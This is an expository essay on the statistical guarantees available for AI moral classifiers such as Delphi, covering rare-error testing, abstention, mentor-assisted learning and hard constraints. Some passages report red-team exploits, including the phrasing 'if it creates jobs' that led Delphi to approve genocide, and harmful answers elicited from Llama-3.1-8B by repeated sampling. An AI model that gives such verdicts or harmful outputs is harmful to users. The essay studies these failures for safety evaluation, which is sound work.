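This standard is not especially strict. At the permitted rate, a system would make an average of 0.4 catastrophic errors over four million queries, the number Delphi's public demonstration received. If a catastrophe instead counts as ten million minor errors, the test needs 300 million cases. Learning theory can't determine how many rude remarks are as bad as a death, so the developer has to make that moral judgement.

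Hoeffding's inequality has no practical use here because its margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. With losses between zero and a million, a margin of 0.1 requires 150 trillion cases. The rule of three needs far fewer because it applies only when the test finds no catastrophic errors.

### Sampling the high-stakes region directly

If R makes up one case in 10,000, a catastrophic error rate of one in 10 million overall corresponds to an error rate of 0.1% within R. A developer who could draw cases at random from R would therefore need 2,995 cases instead of 30 million. The draws must contain the same mix of high-stakes cases that users bring, and cases she writes herself may not have that mix.

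To draw from R, she also has to recognise high-stakes cases before testing the classifier on them, which is itself a classification problem. Suppose a program flags 1% of all cases and catches everything in R. One flagged case in 100 is then high-stakes, so people would need to read about 30,000 flagged cases to find 299, instead of the 3 million they would read without the program.

But if the program misses a tenth of R, the 299 cases come only from the other nine-tenths, and the classifier could be wrong on everything the program missed. If the classifier makes no errors on the 299, the limit on its error in R is 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%, instead of 1%.

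Checking the program for missed cases again takes millions of labelled cases. To show that it misses at most 1% of R, the developer has to show that at most one case in a million is both high-stakes and unflagged, which by the rule of three takes 3 million random cases without a miss. She may need to do this only once, because she can use the same program to test later versions of the classifier as long as users' questions don't change. Recognising that a life is at stake may also be easier than deciding what should be done. Still, a program built on the same language model as the classifier may miss the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

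Sometimes a simple rule can define the region R exactly. For a software agent, R could be every action that deletes a file with no backup or transfers more than $10,000, which ordinary code can check without error. But the guarantee then covers only those actions, and an agent that emailed a patient's records to a stranger would do serious harm outside R.

### Importance weighting

A developer can also sample high-stakes cases more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. She draws cases from a distribution Q in which they are common, and multiplies the cost of each error by D(x)/Q(x), the probability of case x in use divided by its probability in the test. The average of these weighted costs is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost under D, because

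sum over x of D(x) × cost(x) = sum over x of Q(x) × [D(x)/Q(x)] × cost(x).

If Q draws half its cases from R, and R makes up one case in 10,000 under D, each high-stakes case has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. A sample of 6,000 then contains about 3,000 high-stakes cases. If the classifier gets them all right, that is enough for the limit of one catastrophic error in 10 million.

This requires knowing the weights. If R is really one case in 1,000, the true expected cost from R is ten times the estimate. Q must also be able to produce every case on which the classifier might err in use, because a failure Q cannot produce adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is under D. Even a case that Q can produce may be too rare in the test. If some kind of case is 1,000 times rarer in the test than in use, most tests will miss it and underestimate the cost, while a test that happens to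 include it may greatly overestimate the cost.

### Guarantees for many groups at once

A developer can list many groups of cases and require low error in each, instead of choosing one region. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, study a learner whose error in every listed group must be at most ε above that of the best rule in H for that group. If the groups don't overlap, the learner can use a different rule in each. Overlapping groups make the problem harder, because the best rule for medical questions and the best rule for teenagers' questions may give different answers for a teenager's medical question. Rothblum and Yona approach the problem through *outcome indistinguishability*, which requires that no test in a given collection can distinguish a model's predicted outcomes from real ones.

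Under the agnostic formula for finite classes, with ε = δ = 5%, reliably comparing the 3.5 billion conjunctions of 20 features takes roughly 20,500 labelled cases from one group. For 100 groups, the union bound raises this only to about 24,200 cases from each group. But a random sample has to be large enough to contain 24,200 cases from the smallest group, which means about 2.4 million cases if that group makes up 1% of D and about 240 million if it makes up 0.01%. These numbers are far above the 299 from the rule of three because they apply to choosing among billions of rules rather than checking one finished classifier.

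Someone still has to list the groups in advance and identify their members. Like any agnostic guarantee, this one also allows many errors in a group if H contains no good rule for it.

### Why no method can cover every individual case

Someone who asks about her own dying father wants a guarantee for her case, and an average over a group of cases may not reassure her. *Conformal prediction*, a popular method for attaching guarantees to individual predictions, returns a set of labels, such as "acceptable", "unacceptable" or both. It uses held-out cases to set the threshold for including a label. With a target of 95%, the set contains the correct label for at least 95% of new cases, whatever the distribution D.

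But this guarantee, too, is an average. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that it doesn't show that a prediction is valid for a given individual. A stronger guarantee, *conditional coverage*, would require the set to contain the correct label at least 95% of the time for every possible case. Vladimir Vovk and others proved in 2005 that when features vary continuously, no method can achieve this for every D without returning trivial sets (recounted in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, 2025).

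Suppose one very specific case is so rare that the sample almost certainly contains neither it nor anything very close to it. The data then look the same whether its correct label is "acceptable" or "unacceptable". To be valid in both situations, the method must include each label in its set at least 95% of the time. It must therefore return both labels at least 90% of the time, which tells the user almost nothing. The same argument applies to every other case.

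This proof doesn't apply if there are only 20 yes/no features, because a large enough sample will contain every combination that occurs under D. But testing a classifier on 299 cases of each combination would take more than 300 million cases, and free text allows far more combinations.

Barber and colleagues found that some weaker but possibly useful guarantees are also hard to achieve. For example, a developer might want at least 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of cases, without listing the groups. She can get this by raising average coverage to 99.95%, since the ε/p limit on the share of wrong sets is then 0.05%/1%, or 5%. But the method will probably return both labels much more often. A stronger guarantee about individual cases requires an assumption that links them, such as that similar cases have similar labels. But a phrase like "if it creates jobs" can make a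 classifier fail on a case very similar to one it gets right.

### Estimating rare failures from few tests

The rule of three uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Researchers have tried to estimate lower failure rates with fewer tests by also measuring how close a model came to failing.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on language models with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of random text, they chose 256 tokens that a model ranked first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Methods based on importance weighting did best. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations did less well but still beat ordinary sampling.

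Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and data in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The importance-weighting methods often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, while the extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, six steps that each have a probability of one in ten make up a one-in-a-million event. Its estimates were less biased, but some were far off. Parulekar and Liu describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, and they tested only these small models.

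Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using small tests to forecast behaviour in larger deployments. They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, which is how often it would produce a given bad output if asked repeatedly. This probability is tiny for most queries, but a larger set of queries is likely to include a riskier one. They assumed that, when the highest probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^(−6) and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^(−4), the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for 100,000.

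Jones and colleagues forecast the highest risk among up to 90,000 queries from tests of 100 to 1,000. For requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Such forecasts can help in deciding where to investigate, but a tenfold underestimate could hide a serious breach of a limit of one in 10 million. They also assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same distribution.

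Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of tests further in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then used importance weighting to estimate how probable those answers were in the original model. With 500 answers, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Their experiments also show that testing each query only once can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they asked each one 10,000 times. A moral classifier that samples its verdicts could likewise judge a case correctly in a test and incorrectly later.

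Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but drew their prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the models fail in actual use.

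OpenAI has instead used real conversations, replaying users' earlier ones and having a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. According to AlgeriaTech News, the estimated rates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true ones, but the method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A limit of one catastrophic error in 10 million is 50 times lower than that threshold.

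These methods are also harder to apply to moral verdicts, because a computer can't check whether a verdict is wrong as easily as it can check whether an answer contains a given token or is too long. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge to identify harmful answers. If such a judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, a true failure rate of one in a million will look like one in 1,000. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the classifier, the estimate may be far too low.

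### What a deliberate search can prove

Developers also look for failures by *red teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A single success proves that a failure exists, without any statistics. One example is Delphi's verdict that genocide is okay "if it creates jobs".

Finding a failure by red teaming doesn't show how often users will meet it. Suppose a red team finds 50 failures in 1,000 attempts. The team chose questions it expected to cause trouble, so the 5% rate applies only to those questions. The failure rate in use could be one in 100 if users often ask similar things, or one in a trillion if they almost never do. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to arise in practice and still miss others because it tried the wrong questions.

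For the same reason, a developer can't apply the rule of three to a search that finds no failures. A thousand unsuccessful attacks would bound the failure rate at 0.3% only if they were random draws from D. It is still encouraging when a skilled team finds no failures, but how encouraging depends on the team's skill, which the rule doesn't measure.

Once a failure is found, usage records can give a lower limit on the overall failure rate. If one query in a million has exactly the wording that causes the failure, and the classifier always gives the same verdict on it, the failure rate is at least one in a million. That is ten times the permitted rate of catastrophic errors in the earlier example, so one grave failure of this kind is enough to reject the classifier. Wu and Hilton point out that a search can also give an unbiased estimate of the whole rate if the developer can calculate how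 much more likely each input was under the search than under D. This is possible for an algorithm that draws inputs with known probabilities from a formally specified distribution, but not for a person who tries whatever comes to mind.

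## Can a classifier that abstains or asks for help be promised more?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the classifier gives a verdict on every case. If it can *abstain*, declining to answer and passing the case to a person, a developer can sometimes guarantee that it makes no errors, even on rare cases. However, it may then abstain on nearly every case.

### Answering only when all the rules agree

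The strictest scheme keeps every rule in H that fits the labelled cases, and gives a verdict only when they all give the same one. Suppose each description has three yes/no features: whether the action harms somebody, whether it breaks a promise and whether it deceives somebody. H contains the 28 conjunctions of these features, and the correct rule, which the learner doesn't know, is "no harm and no deception". The table shows what happens as labelled cases arrive.

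| Labelled case | Features present | Label | Rules left | Combinations answered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 28 | 0 |
| Handing in a lost wallet | None | acceptable | 8 | 1 |
| Mugging a stranger | Harm | unacceptable | 4 | 5 |
| Missing a lunch date because of a flat tyre | Broken promise | acceptable | 2 | 6 |
| Lying to get a day off | Deception | unacceptable | 1 | 8 |

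After the lost wallet, each of the eight remaining rules forbids a different combination of the three faults, from none to all three. The mugging eliminates the four rules that allow harm. The other four reject every harmful action, so the classifier can reject a harmful lie without having been trained on one. It still abstains on a harmless lie, because two of the four rules accept it.

The classifier is never wrong. The correct rule fits every label, so it is always among the rules that remain, and when those rules all agree, they agree with the correct one. This argument doesn't depend on the distribution D, so it holds for rare cases, after a distribution shift, and against someone searching for mistakes.

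The guarantee requires correct labels and a correct rule that belongs to H. If an annotator marks the missed lunch "unacceptable" by mistake, every remaining rule labels all broken promises unacceptable, and the classifier does the same without abstaining. Even if every label is correct, the classifier gets surgery with the patient's agreement wrong. The surgery has the same three features as the mugging, so every remaining rule labels it unacceptable.

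### The price in abstentions

How often the classifier abstains depends on how rich H is. If H contains every function of the features, the no-free-lunch argument applies, and the classifier answers only for combinations of feature values it has already seen.

Conjunctions can be almost as bad. In the earlier example, with 20 features, all combinations equally common, and a correct rule with ten conditions, a random sample of 500 cases has a 61% chance of containing no acceptable action. The rule that rejects everything then fits the sample, but so does any rule that accepts only a single combination missing from it. Because these rules disagree on every missing combination, the classifier abstains on at least 99.95% of combinations, although 500 cases are enough for an ordinary PAC guarantee of 5% error.

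A learner that chooses which cases to have labelled does far better. It can start from one acceptable case, change each of the 20 features in turn, and request a label for each changed case. A change that makes the action unacceptable reveals a condition of the rule, so 21 labels are enough to classify all 1,048,576 combinations correctly. In practice, someone has to write a realistic case for each change, and it may be hard to add harm to an action while leaving everything else the same.

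According to *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan required in 1988 that a classifier make no errors and rarely abstain. The paper also reports a 1990 result by Jyrki Kivinen on how many examples this takes. For rules that require each of several measurements to lie within a range, the number grows exponentially, even if all cases are equally likely and the distribution never changes.

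*"Knows what it knows" learning*, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008, applies a similar standard to cases that arrive one at a time in any order. The learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", and it receives the right answer whenever it says the latter. With conjunctions of 20 features, a learner that predicts by majority vote makes at most 31 mistakes. A learner that is not allowed any mistakes might have to ask about all 1,048,576 combinations if the correct rule rejects everything.

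With a continuous feature, a learner may keep asking questions indefinitely. Suppose practising the drums is acceptable until some unknown time, and the labelled examples show only that 9 p.m. is acceptable and 11 p.m. isn't. Each new case can fall in the remaining gap, and each answer narrows the gap without closing it. Goldwasser and colleagues mention work by Sayedi and others on the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions in this setting.

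Research on *selective classification* focuses on this trade-off. It aims for accuracy on the cases the classifier answers, and uses *coverage*, the share of cases answered, to measure what is lost by abstaining. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) places a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener in this tradition, which goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Most work in this tradition assumes that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the training data.

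### Test cases from any source

Goldwasser and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their learner, Rejectron, takes labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled cases from deployment, and the unlabelled cases may come from any distribution.

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the labelled cases.
2. Search H for a rival rule that agrees with h on every labelled case but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new cases, counting only those that h would still answer.
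3. Abstain wherever h and the rival disagree, then search again. Stop when there is no such rival.

Suppose the labels show that drumming is acceptable from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. and unacceptable after 11 p.m., and h accepts it until 11 p.m. If 30% of the new questions are about 9 p.m., a rule that accepts drumming only until 6 p.m. is a rival. Rejectron then abstains on questions about times between 6 p.m. and 11 p.m., where the two rules differ.

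Errors are few because the search has stopped. The correct rule agrees with h on every labelled case, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new cases, the correct rule would count as a rival and the search would have continued. Rejectron never abstains on a training case, and a generalisation argument shows that it abstains on few new cases from the same distribution.

For a class of VC dimension d, with n labelled and n unlabelled cases, let

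ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron gives a wrong verdict on at most a fraction 2ε* of cases in use and abstains on at most a fraction ε* of cases from the training distribution. For weighted sums of 20 features and δ = 5%, lowering these limits to 10% and 5% takes about 975,000 cases from training and as many from use. The ordinary bound required 9,700 cases for a 5% error without any shift. Much of this increase is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, every learner needs a number of cases proportional to d/ε².

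The limit on abstentions is weaker for cases in use than for training cases, since a classifier ought to abstain often when everything is unfamiliar. It equals the training limit plus the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and use distributions give to the same set of cases. In the earlier example, medical questions rose from 1% on a website to 60% in a hospital. If nothing else changed, the distance is 59 percentage points. With a training limit of 5%, the classifier may then abstain on up to 64% of the hospital's questions.

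A second version of the theorem covers a batch chosen by an adversary who can inspect h. This matters because anyone who finds one mistake can repeat it, as visitors to Delphi's demonstration did with "if I really want to". A fixed abstention rule would miss the repetition, but Rejectron can detect a suspicious cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a simple version of their method on only lower-case handwritten letters, then tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. It was highly accurate, and most of the letters it declined to classify were capitals.

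Two features of the method make it less suitable for moral use. It needs the whole batch before it can decide where to abstain, so it suits a nightly review of posts better than a chatbot that has to reply at once. It also ignores disagreements that affect a fraction of the batch smaller than ε. If one question in 10,000 is high-stakes, Rejectron may answer all such questions even when the rules that fit the labels disagree about them. The adversarial theorem guarantees an error of at most 5% with about 325,000 training cases and as many test cases. That allows about 16,000 wrong verdicts, all of which an adversary could make grave.

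The theorems assume that the correct rule belongs to a class H of finite VC dimension and that the labels follow it in both settings. If the best rule in H has an error of η in both, no learner can guarantee errors and abstentions much below the order of √η, which is around 10% when η is 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method to excuse unrepresentative training data, since abstentions may fall mostly on one group. For example, a classifier trained on American crowdworkers' verdicts might abstain on most of the questions from everyone else.

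### Accepting or rejecting a whole set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposed a coarser form of abstention. Its learner also sees labelled training cases and unlabelled cases from deployment, but it accepts or rejects the whole deployment set. If it accepts, then with high probability its classifier's expected error in deployment is at most ε. It must also accept with high probability when the distribution hasn't changed, which prevents it from simply rejecting everything.

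One of their tests compares averages. For 20 yes/no features, the learner might check how often each feature and each of the 190 pairs of features occurs. If these frequencies differ too much from those in training, the learner rejects the set. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training cases and uses the polynomial's sign as the verdict. More complicated rules require checks on larger combinations of features.

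This requires no assumption about the distribution in use, which can't be checked without such a test. But the efficient algorithms need assumptions about the training distribution and H. For decision trees, for example, every combination of features must be equally common in training, so each feature must be present in half of the cases. Everyday moral questions don't meet this condition, since few of them involve harm or deception.

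The labels must also follow the same rule from H in both settings. If no rule in H fits both perfectly, the guaranteed error includes a multiple of λ, the lowest combined error that any rule in H achieves across the two settings. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

They also found that testing for shift can be much harder than ordinary learning. One of their examples, *monotone* rules, has a natural moral reading: every feature is a fault, and adding a fault never makes an unacceptable action acceptable. Ordinary learning of these rules takes time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of features, while any learner that meets their standard needs time exponential in the number of features.

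A learner that abstains on single cases can also judge whole sets, by rejecting a set when it would abstain on too many of its cases. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that the two kinds of learning are equivalent if they have to work for every training distribution. However, Klivans and colleagues report strong evidence that learning that has to work for every training distribution takes impractically long, even for conjunctions.

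Later work therefore keeps some assumptions about the training data. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the whole-set test to networks with a fixed number of layers, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a newer method for abstaining on individual cases. *Learning When to Stop* applies Rejectron's approach to agents that imitate a sequence of actions. All of these results bound an average error, so the ε/p limit still applies in the high-stakes region R.

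### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) focuses its guarantee on avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. An agent faces T cases in sequence, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding it in all T cases.

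The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's chance. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as T grows. This is far stricter than the usual aim of a small average regret, which would allow an occasional catastrophe. They also want the agent to ask for help in a share of cases that approaches zero.

The agent never observes how risky an action was, so it can learn only from the mentor. To make that possible, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*. If the agent copies the mentor's answer from an old case x′ to a new case x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own answer to x would give by at most

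L × distance between x and x′,

where L is a constant. In other words, advice about one case is nearly as safe in a very similar one.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of cases can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly avoid it. Their proof divides the cases into many small sections, and the right action in one section reveals nothing about the right action in another, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but there are so many that the total risk approaches 100%.

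The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. A finite VC dimension is enough if the cases aren't too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary picks every case, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks the mentor whenever no earlier case with the same recommended action is close enough. It also asks at random now and then so that it keeps learning.

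The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk each one adds. Multiplying these two limits gives the guarantee. If the agent makes 31 mistakes and each adds a risk of at most one in 100,000, the total added risk is at most 0.031%.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents whose actions affect the situations they face next. To meet the guarantee, such an agent must do its job well as well as stay safe. They proved that its average performance approaches the mentor's while the share of cases in which it asks for help approaches zero.

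They also improved the bound on the number of questions. With n features, it now grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), compared with T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 result. For one feature and a million cases, that means about 32,000 questions instead of 100,000, ignoring constant factors. The table gives the same comparison for larger numbers of features.

| Features | Share of a million cases in which the agent asks | Cases needed before the share falls to 10% |
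|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 20 | 72% | 10^42 |

These are upper bounds, and an agent that starts with a good set of labelled cases might ask for help much less often. But the agent has to cover the space of possible cases with questions, and that space grows exponentially with the number of features. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, their bounds are only barely better than asking every time, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure the similarity of cases perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

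For a moral classifier, the similarity assumption is the hardest of these to satisfy. "Performing genocide" and "performing genocide if it creates jobs" differ by a few words and deserve the same verdict. "Giving a patient her insulin" and "giving a patient her sister's insulin" differ by one word, but the second could kill her. Local generalisation holds only if the distance measure puts the second pair far apart, so its designer must already know which differences matter morally.

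### Abstaining when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor available. The agent can do nothing, which is always worth zero, or act, which can bring a limited benefit or an unlimited loss. It starts with a policy that works well on familiar cases, and it observes the result whenever it acts.

Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent that always acts on its first case can have an infinite expected loss. They also proved that if every case is very unfamiliar, no agent can reliably learn when to act. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region of fairly familiar cases, and stops acting in any part of that region where results show that acting does harm. Its average regret approaches zero if the cases are i.i.d. and similar cases have similar results.

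Abstaining would suit a filter that can hold a post back for an hour. It works poorly when a parent asks whether to wait before calling an ambulance, because silence may be the worst response. In such cases, abstaining is safe only if the classifier's default is safe advice, such as "call the ambulance now".

### The helper, the class of rules and the network's confidence

Asking for help limits the agent's risk to a little more than the mentor's, so the mentor has to be reliable. If a mentor misjudges one grave case in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 400 such cases is 33%. A classifier that always defers to her has the same risk. If she shares a prejudice with the annotators, asking her won't correct their labels.

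The person asked for help must also have time to answer. If Delphi's public demonstration had abstained on 5% of its four million queries and a person had spent two minutes on each of those, the work would have taken nearly 6,700 hours, or almost four years for one full-time employee. A surgeon standing beside a robot can step in immediately, but someone who writes to a chatbot at 3 a.m. may need an answer before any employee reads the question.

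Requiring H to contain the correct rule creates a dilemma for large networks. A small class probably doesn't contain the correct moral rule, in which case its rules can all give the same wrong verdict. A class as rich as all large networks might contain it, but such networks can fit even random labels. For almost any new case, one network that fits every training label outputs "acceptable" and another outputs "unacceptable". The strict scheme would then abstain on nearly everything, and the bound for Rejectron would be vacuous.

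Developers usually use a different test, letting a network abstain when its confidence is low. A confidence score of 99% comes from one setting of the weights, and another setting could fit the same labels but give the opposite verdict. Even if 99% of verdicts with that score are correct, the wrong 1% could include every high-stakes case.

Training several networks and abstaining when they disagree comes closer to the strict scheme, but it checks only a few of the rules that fit the labels. If 1% of the networks that fit the labels would classify some case differently from the rest, ten networks drawn at random would include none of that 1% about 90% of the time. Networks built on the same base model aren't random draws, and they may well make the same mistake.

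A developer can still use these methods by treating the network and its confidence threshold as one finished system and testing it on fresh cases from R, counting only wrong verdicts as errors. The guarantee then comes from this test rather than from the confidence scores. The rule of three applies as before, and a classifier that abstains on its doubtful cases is more likely to pass.

### Fixed rules over a learned classifier

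Another way to protect the gravest cases is to add rules that people have written. The Delphi Hybrid system of Jiang and colleagues includes the principle "do not kill", but its principles only contribute votes, and the system can overrule them.

Delphi's verdicts on the full description or a rewording of it each have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on parts of the description and the verdicts of the moral rules each have a weight of 1. The system keeps the set of verdicts with the highest score, which is the total weight of the verdicts it keeps plus one point for every contradictory pair from which it drops at least one verdict.

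Suppose Delphi accepts a description of a killing and a rewording of it, while one rule based on "do not kill" rejects both. Keeping Delphi's two verdicts and dropping the rule scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Keeping only the rule scores 1 + 2 = 3. The system therefore drops the rule and accepts the killing. It would take seven such rule votes to outweigh Delphi's two verdicts. Jiang and colleagues wrote more than one rule for each principle, so one principle can supply several votes, but there is no guarantee of seven.

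The system also has to recognise the cases a rule covers. Delphi Hybrid uses a language model called COMET to infer things like a person's intentions and an action's likely effects, then searches the results for morally important terms. If COMET doesn't infer that withholding insulin may cause death, the rule against killing may never apply. An advantage of the hybrid is that a person can trace which verdicts produced the answer and adjust the rules. Its better test results on morally charged queries are evidence that the rules help, but they don't guarantee that it will judge every case of killing correctly.

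A developer who wants a guarantee can make the rule a *hard constraint*, which overrides the classifier whenever its condition is met. For example, ordinary code can block every attempt to delete a file that has no backup, however the request is worded and whatever the classifier outputs. This guarantee needs no sample and holds for every distribution, as long as the code is correct and the agent has no other way to delete files.

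The constraint covers only the actions its condition describes. It ensures that the system never approves them, but it doesn't ensure that rejecting them is right. For example, a strict ban on killing would forbid killing a bear to save a child, which Delphi classifies as acceptable. Constraints can also conflict, for instance if one forbids disclosing a patient's records and another forbids withholding information that could save a life.

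Sending the covered cases to a person avoids some of these wrong rejections. Suppose a program flags 1% of all queries, including 99% of those in R, and the system abstains on every flagged query. The system can then give a wrong verdict on at most 1% of the cases in R, even if the underlying classifier is wrong about all of them. For a service with four million queries, people would have to answer about 40,000. The developer would still need millions of labelled cases to verify that the program misses so few cases in R, unless an exact rule defines R.
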